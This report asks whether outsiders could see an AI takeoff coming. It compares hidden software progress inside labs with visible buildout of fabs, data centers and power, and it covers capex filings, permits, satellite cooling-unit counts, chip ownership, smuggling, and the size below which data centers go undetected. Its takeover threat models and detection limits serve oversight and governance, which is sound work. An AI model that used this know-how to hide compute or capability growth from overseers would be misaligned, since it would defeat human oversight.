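# Would outsiders see an AI takeoff coming? Visible construction and hidden software progress as warning signs

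## What are the two routes to takeoff, and who would be watching?

An AI takeoff is a period in which AI capabilities rise much faster than before because AI does a growing share of the work of improving AI. The idea goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that a machine able to surpass every human at intellectual work could also design better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Writers still use his phrase for a very fast takeoff, but they haven't settled how fast it must be. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) set no threshold in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) have in mind years' worth of advances arriving within months or less, and leave a precise definition to later work.

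Chan and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and universities, report that AI systems now write most of the code at the companies that build them. They think the productivity gains are not yet large enough to set off an intelligence explosion, but that newer systems are probably getting close.

Whether anyone outside those companies would notice depends on what drives the progress. Part of it comes from compute, the computing capacity that companies use to develop and run AI systems. Chips differ in speed, so analysts measure compute in H100-equivalents (H100e), where a chip that does twice the work of Nvidia's H100 counts as two. The rest of the progress comes from software, meaning the algorithms and data used to train a model and the techniques that engineers add after training.

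Researchers combine compute and algorithmic progress in a measure called effective compute, which is roughly how much compute older software would need to get the same result. Davidson and colleagues, citing the research group Epoch AI, say effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, with compute rising 4.2-fold and algorithms improving threefold. An outsider who counted every AI chip on Earth would therefore already miss the threefold gain from algorithms.

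The hardware route to takeoff depends on better chips and on the buildout, which means building and equipping chip factories (fabs), data centers and power supply. The other route is the software loop, in which AI systems improve AI algorithms, data and code, and the improved systems do the next round of that work on existing machines.

### Three feedback loops

Davidson and colleagues split the hardware route in two, which gives three loops in all.

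In the software loop, AI takes over the research and engineering inside an AI company. For example, it finds a better training algorithm, the company uses that algorithm to train a new model, and the new model is better at finding algorithms. The main delay is the training run, which takes about three months for a leading model. Engineers can also improve an existing model in far less time by fine-tuning it or giving it better tools and prompts.

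The chip technology loop raises the quality of chips. Here AI does the research and design work of firms such as Nvidia, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC and the Dutch toolmaker ASML. The better chips run more and better AI, which goes back to work on chips. The loop needs no new fabs, but the existing ones have to adopt the new technology and turn out enough chips to matter, which takes many months. A fab can start on a new design within weeks. Matching the existing stock of AI chips takes much longer: Nvidia's revenue from them has doubled about every 12 months, and if revenue is a fair guide to numbers, it would take about 12 months to make as many as already exist. (A company could shorten the wait by giving its largest training runs a bigger share of the new chips.)

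The chip production loop increases the number of chips. Robots mine the materials and build and run the fabs, and the extra chips train AI that designs better robots. A new fab takes years to build.

Davidson and colleagues expect the loops to start in that order. Software work is entirely virtual, and AI companies have direct access to their own workflows and can generate their own training data. Much knowledge about chipmaking passes from master to apprentice at other firms, and hardware experiments have to happen in the physical world. Chip production also needs advanced robots, and robotics has progressed slowly. Each loop would probably keep running when the next one starts, so Davidson and colleagues describe three kinds of explosion.

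| Explosion | Loops at work | Who would control it |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Software | Owners of existing AI chips and algorithms, most likely in the US and possibly a single company |
| AI-technology | Software and chip technology | The same owners, with indirect influence for chip supply firms in the US, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands |
| Full-stack | All three | Those groups plus mining, construction and energy firms, with a larger part for China and the Gulf states |

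If nothing like regulation or war interfered, they estimate about a 50% chance that a software explosion would keep accelerating, compared with about 75% for an AI-technology explosion and about 90% for a full-stack one. The software estimate depends on r, the returns to research effort, which determines whether progress speeds up or fades once AI does all the research.

The loops also differ in how far they could go. Davidson and colleagues estimate that software could raise effective compute by about 13 orders of magnitude (a factor of ten trillion) before hitting physical limits. Chip technology could add about six more, and chip production about five, or 14 if it used all the sun's energy. By their rule of thumb, three orders of magnitude equal one jump the size of GPT-3 to GPT-4, so software alone could provide about four such jumps. These numbers are very rough, but they suggest that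 without industry in space, software, which needs no construction, could contribute more than the other two loops combined.

### Why the fast loop is also the hidden one

A fab needs land, permits, a power supply and machines from suppliers in several countries, so hundreds of people at other firms have to know about it. Satellites can also photograph it repeatedly during the years before it makes a chip. A new AI model is a file that one company copies onto machines it already runs. Chan and colleagues note that the company can then use it for further research almost immediately, without anyone outside having to sell, approve or deliver anything.

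The machines that a leading company already has may well be enough. Chan and colleagues start from OpenAI's capacity to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day (tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write). In one benchmark, models produced about 500,000 tokens on research tasks of up to eight hours. At that rate, OpenAI's capacity would yield 20 million researcher-days of work per day, though Chan and colleagues say the true figure could be ten times higher or lower. The estimate assumes that expert-level systems will need about as much computing power to run as today's, which could easily be wrong. But even a hundredth of the low figure of 2 million would be equivalent to 20,000 researchers, and leading companies employ only thousands.

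The faster routes are not always the easier ones to hide. Chip technology is only partly hidden, because the design work can stay as private as software but the chips have to pass through a factory and a supply chain. In one scenario that Davidson and colleagues describe, a software explosion runs for months and improves technology so much that chipmaking speeds up too, so cranes and new power lines would be a late sign. If the software loop is weak, fast progress has to wait for construction that almost anyone can see.

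Davidson and colleagues argue that a software explosion would concentrate power because it needs so few parties, perhaps one company with enough chips and the best algorithms. That also means few people would witness it, and they would all work for the company that stands to gain. A full-stack explosion would spread power because it needs the cooperation of whole industries. Outsiders might still miss it, even though more people would be involved. Davidson and colleagues think it could favor countries with permissive regulation, such as China and Saudi Arabia, where there would be few permits for outsiders to read.

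### Local and sudden, or broad and gradual?

People argued about what outsiders would notice long before these estimates existed. In late 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated whether a generally intelligent AI could improve itself very quickly, or "foom". Their blog posts now make up *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate eBook*.

Hanson (2017) describes the scenario in *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now*, though he doubts it. A small team with tiny resources by global standards finds one big improvement in the design of its AI, and the improved AI helps the team find several more. Other teams improve much less in the meantime. Within hours to months, the system outperforms the rest of the world combined at some key task, such as innovation or theft. Outsiders would have almost no warning, because the project would be too small to attract attention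 beforehand, and it would move too fast to stop afterwards. Yudkowsky therefore argues for early action. As Hanson restated the argument in a 2019 interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, if nobody can say when or where the explosion will start, the only safe time to prepare is now.

Hanson expected something more like the Industrial Revolution. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a later account of the debate, describes this as a gradual process in which many people improve many technologies over decades or centuries. The central question in the AI Impacts interview is how "lumpy" progress is, meaning how much of it comes in a few large jumps. Hanson pointed out that the most cited papers account for a fairly small fraction of all citations, and that the best locomotives improved mostly in small steps over time. AlphaGo, which beat the best human Go players,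 was a lump, but Hanson thought it was in line with 70 years of earlier lumps in computing. He therefore expected concrete signs of trouble before it was too late, and advised mostly waiting for them.

Both sides made some forecasts that have aged badly. Hanson thought in 2019 that AI was probably at least a century away. The tiny unknown team looks no better, since the leading labs employ thousands of people and spend enormous sums in public, and outsiders at least know where to look. Hanson's evidence about lumpiness also has a gap, because it comes from things the public can see, such as citations and locomotives. Progress can be smooth inside a lab and still reach everyone else as a jump if the lab works with several generations of a model before releasing one.

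Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, put the gradual view in a form that anyone could check against economic statistics. By his 2018 definition, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, which would be hard to miss. AI Impacts compared the definition with estimates of past world output and found two apparent cases of a faster takeoff, one of them between 4000 and 3000 BC. Yudkowsky rejected the test and expected output to stay on trend until very near the end, partly because regulation and slow adoption can hold capable systems back from the economy. He seems right at least that output is a poor warning sign, because it reflects adoption, and a company can use a new model in its own research long before the wider economy does.

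Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, described AI improvement as the work of many separate services rather than a single machine that rewrites itself. These services could take over the loosely connected tasks of AI research one by one, such as developing training algorithms or building benchmarks, and improvements would lead to further improvements across the whole system. Drexler called this automation a leading indicator of faster technological progress. Because capabilities would emerge step by step, people would gain broad experience with AI that misbehaves without causing catastrophe, though Drexler warned that extreme risks could still arrive sooner than expected. In a retrospective four years later, Drexler wrote that strongly recursive improvement in basic research had not yet occurred, and that language models might make general-purpose agents easier to build than the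 report had assumed.

Drexler's indicator is probably the most useful part of the dispute for outsiders, because it measures the cause of a takeoff rather than its effects. But it is hard for outsiders to observe, since even a large number of services can all run inside one company. Chan and colleagues point out that companies use the relevant systems internally first, that much of the data exists only inside those companies, and that AI could take over a substantial part of the research without outsiders seeing it.

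### Four observers

An outsider is anyone without access to a lab's internal systems. This includes the public and most government officials, though the two groups can get very different information.

The public, including journalists, investors and independent researchers, can test released models, buy satellite images, and read company announcements, financial filings and building permits. But it cannot make a company answer questions, and it knows little about internal deployment (a company's use of its own AI systems in its work) unless the company or an employee chooses to share information.

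A lab's home government can use the law to demand records, question staff and send in auditors, so in principle it could see almost everything. But in practice it gets only the information its rules require, and Chan and colleagues find that current reporting rules either do not adequately cover the use of AI in a company's own research or do not specify which indicators to report.

A rival state has no such legal claim, but it has its own satellites, trade records and spies, and may know more than the public about a foreign data center. Even so, it may not know whether the chips inside are serving customers or doing research. It may have to act on a guess, and Chan and colleagues warn that the prospect of a decisive lead could tempt rivals into preemptive action.

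Inspectors admitted under an international agreement can go inside, but only on the agreement's terms. They might be allowed to count the chips at a declared site but not to examine the code running on them. They also cannot inspect hidden chips or data centers until someone finds them.

### A question that evidence can test

"Would outsiders see it coming?" is too vague to answer, since someone will always be able to point to a sign after the event. A better quantity is usable warning, the time that a sign leaves for action:

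usable warning = (date of the dangerous capability − date of the first detectable sign) − time to confirm the sign − time to respond

Suppose a sign of fast software progress appears six months before a dangerous capability, officials need three months to confirm it, and a response takes another six. The response would finish three months too late, even though the sign was real. If a construction site provided the warning two years ahead, the same confirmation and response would finish with 15 months to spare.

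A lab's records can show when a past model began to speed up the lab's research, and public data can show when an outsider could first have known. The gap between the two dates is evidence of how long such progress can stay hidden. False alarms also matter, because a government that has reacted to three ordinary data centers may ignore a later one that is a real warning sign. For each route and each of the four observers, we need to ask which sign comes first, how often it misleads, and whether it leaves any usable warning.

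## What signs does a buildout of fabs, data centers and power leave, and how early?

A large AI data center leaves traces for years before it runs any AI. The companies behind it usually tell investors about the spending first. Then they apply for power and permits, builders clear the land and put up the halls, and the chips go in last. OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, is a good example because its developer, Crusoe, has disclosed a lot about it. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* puts the campus's cost at $32 billion, its construction time at about two years, and its plot at more than 450 soccer fields. Its eight buildings together need about 1.2 gigawatts (GW). One gigawatt is 1,000 megawatts (MW), roughly enough electricity for a million American homes.

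### Spending plans and chip orders

Large technology companies give early forecasts of their capital spending (spending on buildings, equipment and other long-lived assets). Fortune (2026) reported that in April 2026 Alphabet told investors to expect significantly higher spending in 2027, eight months before that year began. Alphabet's forecasts have tended to be too low. It raised its figure for 2025 from $85 billion to at least $91 billion within three months, according to Fortune (2025). Its range for 2026 rose from $175–185 billion to $195–205 billion by the summer, as EMARKETER reported in *Big Tech’s AI spending spree lives or dies on enterprise demand*.

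Amazon plans to spend $220 billion in 2026, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, according to figures collected in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The total is as much as $740 billion, up from about $410 billion for the same four companies in 2025, according to *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026).

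Contracts show planned spending further ahead. Bloomberg counted more than $3 trillion in future commitments by these four companies and Oracle, according to *AI基建掀起军备竞赛* (2026) on the Chinese technology site IT之家. About $1.3 trillion of that is future lease payments. Alphabet's commitments passed $1 trillion, nearly eight times the figure a year earlier. Almost half of Meta's $800 billion is for data center leases that have not started yet, some lasting up to 30 years. The totals include unrelated items such as content licenses, and they don't give locations. The company that reports a commitment may also not be the one that uses the hardware. Oracle owns the hardware at Abilene, for example, but OpenAI uses it.

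Chip orders show up in the seller's financial reports. Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter ending October 25, 2026, about twice as much as a year before, including $107.6 billion from data centers. Revenue is a late sign, because the chips have already left the factory. Nvidia's commitments to buy from its suppliers are an earlier one, and these have risen from $279 billion to $390 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the company's filing. Judging by its profit margin, the goods Nvidia sold that quarter cost it about $29 billion. At that rate, the commitments would cover more than three years of purchases, so Nvidia is evidently preparing to sell far more, or to pay far more for parts.

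### Land, power and permits

A developer then needs a site and electricity. More than four years can pass between buying the land and delivering the data center, according to *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (2026) by Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros of SemiAnalysis, a firm that sells data center forecasts to investors.

Much of that time can be spent waiting for a grid connection. The average wait in the US is four years, up from 12 to 18 months in 2022, according to the trade magazine Electrical Contractor. A connection request is therefore one of the earliest local signs, but also one of the least reliable. In April 2026 the Texas grid operator was assessing more than 410 GW of requests from large users, over 87% of them data centers, while the state's record demand is about 85 GW. Knuhtsen and colleagues consider 311 GW of the data center demand in that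 queue to be phantom. Speculative requests began to slow after Texas required developers to pay a study fee of at least $100,000 and prove that they control the site.

Announcements can also be unreliable signs of a buildout. One developer promised a 5 GW campus called Data City, with the first 300 MW in 2026, but satellite images show no work at the site.

Some builders avoid the queue by generating their own power. At least three of the seven Stargate sites in the US will use on-site gas plants, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), and Abilene started on gas before it scaled up with grid power. This removes some of the early warning that a grid request gives, but gas turbines need an air quality permit, as do the diesel generators that almost every data center keeps for emergencies. The permit application lists the number of generators and the capacity of each, and often includes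 blueprints, the address and the number of buildings. Latitude Media reports that a large site typically takes more than a year to get power after it has its permits.

A permit only covers what the company has asked for. At xAI's Colossus site in Memphis, local rules allowed 15 temporary gas turbines, but an aerial photograph from spring 2025 showed 35, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

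Paperwork can also reveal delays that satellite images don't show. At the Stargate site in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, images from February 2026 showed foundation work that looked on schedule, and Epoch AI projected completion in late 2028. Knuhtsen and colleagues tracked the site's gas supply instead. In March, the State Land Office refused to let its supply pipeline cross state land. In April, Oracle withdrew its turbine applications and filed for fuel cells, which still needed the pipeline. In May, the federal energy regulator opened a full review of the route. Knuhtsen and colleagues now expect no power at the site until 2029.

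Analysts disagree about how common such delays are. Sightline Climate, a research firm, expected 30% to 50% of the large data centers due in 2026 to be late. Knuhtsen and colleagues reply that most of the missing capacity was never realistic, and that their own forecast for data centers that the big cloud companies build themselves changed by only about 1% in six months. They have a product to sell, but they are probably right that counting announcements exaggerates the failures. Even so, SynMax, which analyzes satellite images, found signs of possible delays at 40% of AI data center sites (Tom's Hardware, *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction*). The companies deny falling behind.

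### Construction from above

Land clearing is usually the first sign visible by satellite. Foundations, steel frames, roofs and cladding follow, then cooling equipment and substations. The European satellite Sentinel-2 provides free images about every three days, sharp enough to show clearing and new buildings if clouds don't block the view. To count the fans on a cooling unit, analysts need commercial images with pixels of 30 centimeters or less, which can cost thousands of dollars each.

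A finished data center building looks much like a warehouse, but outsiders can recognize it by the equipment around it: cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators, and a substation to bring in grid power.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) reports that the sites it tracked took, or were due to take, 1 to 3.6 years to go from the start of construction to 1 GW of power. At Abilene, construction began in the second quarter of 2024. The first two buildings were probably fully operational by late September 2025, and four of the eight by April 2026. Epoch AI assumes that a building starts operating 150 days after its roof is finished, or later if cooling or power equipment is still missing.

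Some projects give much less warning. xAI reportedly built its first Colossus cluster in 122 days, after hearing that it would take two years. The company used an existing factory, so there was no land clearing or new building for outsiders to notice beforehand.

Satellite images are particularly useful for catching exaggerated claims of progress. In the United Arab Emirates, the builder Khazna announced on April 21, 2025 that the steel structures of its Ajman data center were complete. An image taken 18 days earlier showed unfinished foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August. Khazna had first promised operation by the third quarter of 2025, then moved the first phase to December 2026. Images were of limited use at the very start of construction. They showed construction yards at the site in May 2024, five months before the project was announced, but there was no sign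 that the yards were for a data center.

### From cooling fans to chips

AI chips sit so close together that one rack of them can draw over 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a typical rack in an ordinary data center. Almost all of that power turns into heat, and the equipment that gets rid of it has to stand outdoors. In its *Methodology*, Epoch AI explains how it works from that equipment to the number of chips inside:

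1. Identify the type of cooling in the image, count the units and count or measure their fans.
2. Estimate the capacity of each unit. Epoch AI does this with a statistical model that it fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products.
3. Work out the IT power, which is the power available for servers and network equipment: IT power = capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead. The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies.
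4. Work out the number of chips: chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × overheads). The overheads, for parts such as memory and networking, multiply to about 1.74 for one of Nvidia's recent servers. At that rate, 100 MW would run about 57,000 chips of 1,000 watts each.
5. Convert the chips to H100e according to their speed.

The images help with only the first three steps. To work out the power and speed of each chip, Epoch AI needs to know the chip model. If the company hasn't disclosed it, Epoch AI assumes that a new building holds the chips its owner was buying about three months earlier.

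The cooling estimate could be off by a factor of two in either direction, depending on how the operator runs the equipment. In the two cases where Epoch AI learned the true cooling capacity, though, its estimates were nearly perfect, and in others they were between 77% and 118% of a figure derived from other evidence, such as a known number of chips. Epoch AI thinks that 80% of its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth, so if it estimates 100 MW, the true figure should usually be between about 70 and 140 MW. But it tuned the model on the same reference data, so errors at unfamiliar sites could be larger.

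Some errors have been much larger. Epoch AI once mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside, though each can hold tens of thousands of chips.

One successful check comes from Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska. An image of one building shows seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, from which the model estimates 210.5 MW of cooling. The water flow in a permit implies about 212 MW. But Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists only 79 MW of IT power per building, while the general formula suggests that much cooling should support at least 175 MW. Spare cooling towers might explain part of the difference, but an accurate cooling estimate doesn't guarantee an accurate estimate of the servers' power.

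Forecasting construction is harder than estimating what is already built. In November 2025, Epoch AI expected five US sites to pass 1 GW of total power between January and July 2026. According to its latest ranking, three appear to have done so: Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle, xAI's Colossus 2 and Abilene. Microsoft's Fayetteville site near Atlanta has 636 MW of IT power, or about 950 MW in total at most. Meta's Prometheus isn't in the top five, so it has less than 473 MW of IT power. This is a fair result, but Epoch AI is checking its own forecasts, and some of the three sites may have reached 1 GW later than forecast.

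### More compute behind the same walls

Outsiders who track a site's power can also miss much of its growth in computing capacity. Epoch AI estimates that the Omaha site now has 199,000 H100 equivalents on 237 MW of IT power, and expects 904,000 on 395 MW by the third quarter of 2028, which is about 4.5 times the computing capacity on 1.7 times the power.

| Building | Start of operation | IT power | Compute |
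|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2024 | 79 MW | 40,000 H100e |
| 2 | November 2024 | 79 MW | 48,000 H100e |
| 3 | June 2026 (estimate) | 79 MW | 111,000 H100e |
| 4 | January 2028 (projected) | 79 MW | 304,000 H100e |
| 5 | July 2028 (projected) | 79 MW | 401,000 H100e |

Compute would grow about 4.5-fold while power grew about 1.7-fold. If the two new buildings held the same mix of chips as the first three, the site would reach only about 332,000 H100e. The other 572,000 would come from better chips. Building 5 would have ten times the compute of building 1 on the same power, yet the two could look almost identical from above.

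The projection could easily be wrong, because buildings 4 and 5 did not exist when a satellite last photographed the site in May 2026. Epoch AI infers the buildings from cleared land, and their chips from trends in efficiency. But the cleared land is a very early sign, visible in October 2025, 27 months before building 4 is due to open. The first building began operating about 28 months after its land was cleared.

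Google could also put new chips into its old buildings. If all three had the compute that Epoch AI projects for building 5, the site would have about 1.2 million H100e, six times as much as now, without using any more power. The buildings might need new cooling inside, but satellite images would show little of this work.

The same gap appears across the industry. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for compute at a single site has doubled every seven months, while the record for power has doubled every ten months. Power also doesn't reliably show which site has the most compute. New Carlisle has the most IT power, at 1,037 MW, but Colossus 2 has about a third more compute with 946 MW.

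### Fabs take longer

Chip fabs give more notice than data centers do. TSMC announced its first fab in Arizona in May 2020, began construction in 2021 and started volume production in late 2024, so outsiders knew about it more than four years before it made chips in quantity. But a new fab is a vague sign of an AI buildout, because many fabs can make processors for phones as well as for AI. The owner can shift production from one to the other without changing the building, so the first public sign of more AI chips may be a chip designer's order or a rise in the designer's sales.

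### What spending figures add to images

Forecasts and leases can come before anyone has cleared the land, but spending comes later. Epoch AI estimates that a data center costs about $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, with $26 billion going to servers and networking and only $12 billion to land and construction. Companies install the chips last, so images can reveal a project long before its largest expenses. At that rate, $740 billion would pay for about 19 GW, though the four companies also spend on many other things.

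Spending figures include chips installed in old buildings, which images miss. Nvidia's sales cover only part of this spending, because Google also designs its own chips, which are counted in Alphabet's total spending. But higher spending doesn't always mean more compute. When Amazon raised its 2026 plan from $200 billion to $220 billion, it cited rising memory costs. Nvidia's costs are rising too, and it has revised its pricing for its 2028 fiscal year in response, according to *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026). Outsiders therefore have to correct for prices before they can estimate the number of chips from spending.

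Neither kind of evidence can distinguish a takeoff from an ordinary investment boom, and both can leave it unclear who is using a site. OpenAI dropped a plan to expand the Abilene site to 2.1 GW, and Microsoft agreed with Crusoe to take a 900 MW site next door. Satellite images would have shown construction continuing, but not the change of tenant.

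## How much of the world's AI computing capacity can outsiders find?

Public researchers can locate a little under half of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI estimates that the sites in its database held 46% of that compute on December 3, 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. The interval is wide partly because Epoch AI has to estimate both the compute at each site and the total that chipmakers have sold.

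The share of the world's AI computing capacity at sites Epoch AI has identified has grown quickly. It was 15% in November 2025, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. By the end of March 2026 it was 26%, or 5.2 million H100 equivalents (H100e), according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center*. In September it was 44%, across 86 sites. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), which examines whether governments could enforce limits on AI hardware, says the identified facilities held 15% of the world's 20.2 million AI chips. This pairs the November share with the world total for the end of March, which is measured in H100e, not individual chips.

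Some of this growth came from giant new sites that were easy to find. The five largest now hold a total of about 4.9 million H100e, according to Epoch AI's *Data centers*, equal to about a quarter of the world's total in March. Epoch AI has also searched more widely, and its list now has 99 sites. The 15% therefore mostly showed how far one research group had got in its search, not the limit of what outsiders could find.

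Some of the missing half isn't hidden, because Epoch AI mostly leaves out data centers that opened before 2024 and so can miss AI chips in older buildings whose locations are publicly known. Most of the sites it tracks are in the US. Data centers that use less than 100 MW are harder to find, and Epoch AI warns that their combined capacity could be significant.

Most searches begin with a written clue. Epoch AI's researchers read that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi. They scanned satellite images of the county until they saw a large area of cleared land, and recognized the buildings from their resemblance to an Amazon site in Indiana. They also came across Amazon and Microsoft sites in New Albany, Ohio, while studying a Meta data center there. The Federation of American Scientists considers satellite images poorly suited to finding data centers from scratch. A site that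 no company, newspaper or permit office has mentioned could therefore go unnoticed even if satellites photograph it every few days.

### Known owners, unknown addresses

Outsiders can identify the owners of far more compute than they can locate. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million H100e (about 78%) to specific companies.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* estimates who owns AI chips without tracking the chips themselves, so its figures are approximate. It starts with the revenue of chip sellers such as Nvidia and AMD, which gives a rough number of chips sold. It then divides these among buyers using the sellers' comments to investors, analysts' estimates and press reports of large purchases. Google and Amazon design their own AI chips, so Epoch AI assigns those chips to the company that designed them. It assigns all of Huawei's AI chips to Chinese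 customers as a group. The method covers so much of the world's AI compute because Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of it at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*.

This produces a total for each company, but Microsoft's total, for example, doesn't show which buildings, or even which countries, its chips are in. On the March figures, at least 10.5 million H100e, more than half of the world's AI compute, had a known owner but no location in Epoch AI's database.

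How much this matters depends on who is looking. A home government could order a company to list its sites, and then visit them. A rival state would have to find the sites itself or trust the list. The public can still use a company's total to check how much it has found. If a company owns a million H100e and the public can locate only 400,000, researchers know that 600,000 are missing.

The remaining 4.5 million H100e had no named owner. Epoch AI attributes about 1.1 million to China and the other 3.4 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten think researchers could trace much of this capacity too with more work, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. They treat that number as a rough upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

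The bound is useful but probably too simple. It assumes that compute with a known owner is not part of a hidden project, but a government might well ask one of its large companies to run one. The total is also an estimate, and an error of only 5% would add or remove a million H100e.

### Smuggled chips

Sales records are also inaccurate when the first buyer secretly passes the chips on. The US has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, which created a market for smugglers. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, about a third of China's total AI compute and 3% of the world's.

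Epoch AI made this estimate in two ways. The first was to count chips that left legitimate supply chains. Indictments and investigative reports describe nearly 300,000 H100e of diverted or missing chips, and two cases account for about 90% of them. In the larger case, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of sending $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips to a front company that passed them on to China. In the other, Megaspeed, a cloud provider in Singapore, reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI allows for the possibility that none of the missing chips reached China, and courts have yet to rule on most of the allegations.

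The known cases are only part of the total, so Epoch AI has to guess what share of smuggling comes to light. Its guess ranges from 10% to 80%, with a median of 25%. If the 300,000 H100e were all genuine and represented 80% of the total, smugglers would have moved 375,000. If they represented 10%, the total would be 3 million. After allowing for false allegations and failed shipments, Epoch AI gets a median of about 530,000 from this method.

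The second method counts chips on sale inside China, where selling them is legal. Journalists found dozens of dealers, and Epoch AI multiplies the probable number of dealers by the number of chips each sells in a year. For 2024 it assumes 38 to 150 dealers, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. It then adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports, which gives a median of about 700,000 H100e.

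The two results are fairly close, which makes a total in the hundreds of thousands more believable. They also overlap with earlier estimates by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, and ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology. But these estimates aren't independent, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024 and Epoch AI borrowed heavily from the CNAS model for its second method.

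Some dealers in smuggled chips told reporters about orders of 200 or 300 chips, and one described an order for 2,000, so many of the chips may be spread among ordinary companies rather than held in secret data centers. Many may instead be in large Chinese data centers that satellites can easily see, in which case outsiders would find the building but underestimate how many chips are inside. *AI Chip Owners* doesn't count smuggled chips as Chinese compute, so it probably attributes many of them to other buyers.

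### How small is too small to see?

A data center that uses less power needs less cooling equipment, so it is harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten assume about 1 kilowatt per H100e. The table applies that ratio to four data center sizes.

| Size | Power | Cooling equipment | Electricity use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100e | 100 MW | Large arrays of towers or chillers, usually near a substation and rows of generators | As much as a large cryptocurrency mine |
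| 10,000 H100e | 10 MW | Cooling towers or a large chiller plant, unusual for such a small building | Visible to the utility, but similar to some factories and hospital campuses |
| 1,000 H100e | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | Similar to a large hotel or a cold-storage warehouse |
| 100 H100e | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Similar to millions of commercial customers |

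A data center with 100,000 H100e is hard to miss if nobody is trying to hide it. Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is a little smaller, with an estimated 81,000 H100e. Although the site is in China, Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes it in detail from satellite images and company statements.

A site with 10,000 H100e could fit into a building of about 2,000 square meters, less than a third of a soccer field. The building would look ordinary apart from its cooling towers. In the US, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. Cooling towers and large water-cooled plants make economic sense only above about 5 to 10 MW, so an array of them beside a small building is a strong clue that it houses a data center.

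That clue disappears at 1,000 H100e. Manufacturers' designs for 1 MW data centers use air-cooled chillers, long boxes on the roof or the ground that supermarkets and mid-size offices also have. At 100 H100e, the facility fits in a 12-meter shipping container, and its outdoor units look like the air conditioning on 43% of American commercial buildings.

A data center draws a steady load day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. Electricity records can therefore help narrow a search, but they don't show which sites run AI. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate by the researchers Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW worldwide, which Pilz and Heim thought was probably an undercount. At least 137 American cryptocurrency mines, with an average capacity of 75 MW, also draw steady power. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 MW raises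 the count to 10,000 to 30,000 data centers, and adds shops, telephone exchanges and cold stores with a similar load.

Electricity records and satellite images fail for different reasons, so they work better together. A building that looks like a warehouse may have an electricity bill too large for a warehouse. But only the home government can easily get the bills, since a rival state would need the local utility's help. Aircraft can take sharper pictures than satellites, and from the side as well as from above, but unlike satellites they need permission to enter the airspace.

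These limits depend on power, so more efficient chips let more compute escape notice. At Horinger, which runs on less efficient Huawei chips, 10 MW supports only about 4,800 H100e. At the density Epoch AI projects for the newest building at Google's Omaha site in 2028, 10 MW would support about 51,000. A rule that inspectors can find anything above 10,000 H100e could therefore become outdated within a few years, even if satellites and analysts got no worse.

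### A test with known sites

The 10 MW limit comes mostly from one test. In 2025 the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer published a program that picks out likely data centers in satellite images so that people can check them by other means. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it recognized every data center above 10 MW in the sample and missed all four below that level. The four used 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW, and one of the smallest was a university cluster.

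The results fit the change in cooling equipment, which is a good reason to take them seriously. But if the program missed every site below 10 MW and the largest site it missed was 3.2 MW, the sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW. The real limit could be anywhere in that range, and 10 MW is just a round number. Four misses are also too few to show that small sites always go undetected. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their limit rests on a single analysis and that more effort might reveal smaller facilities.

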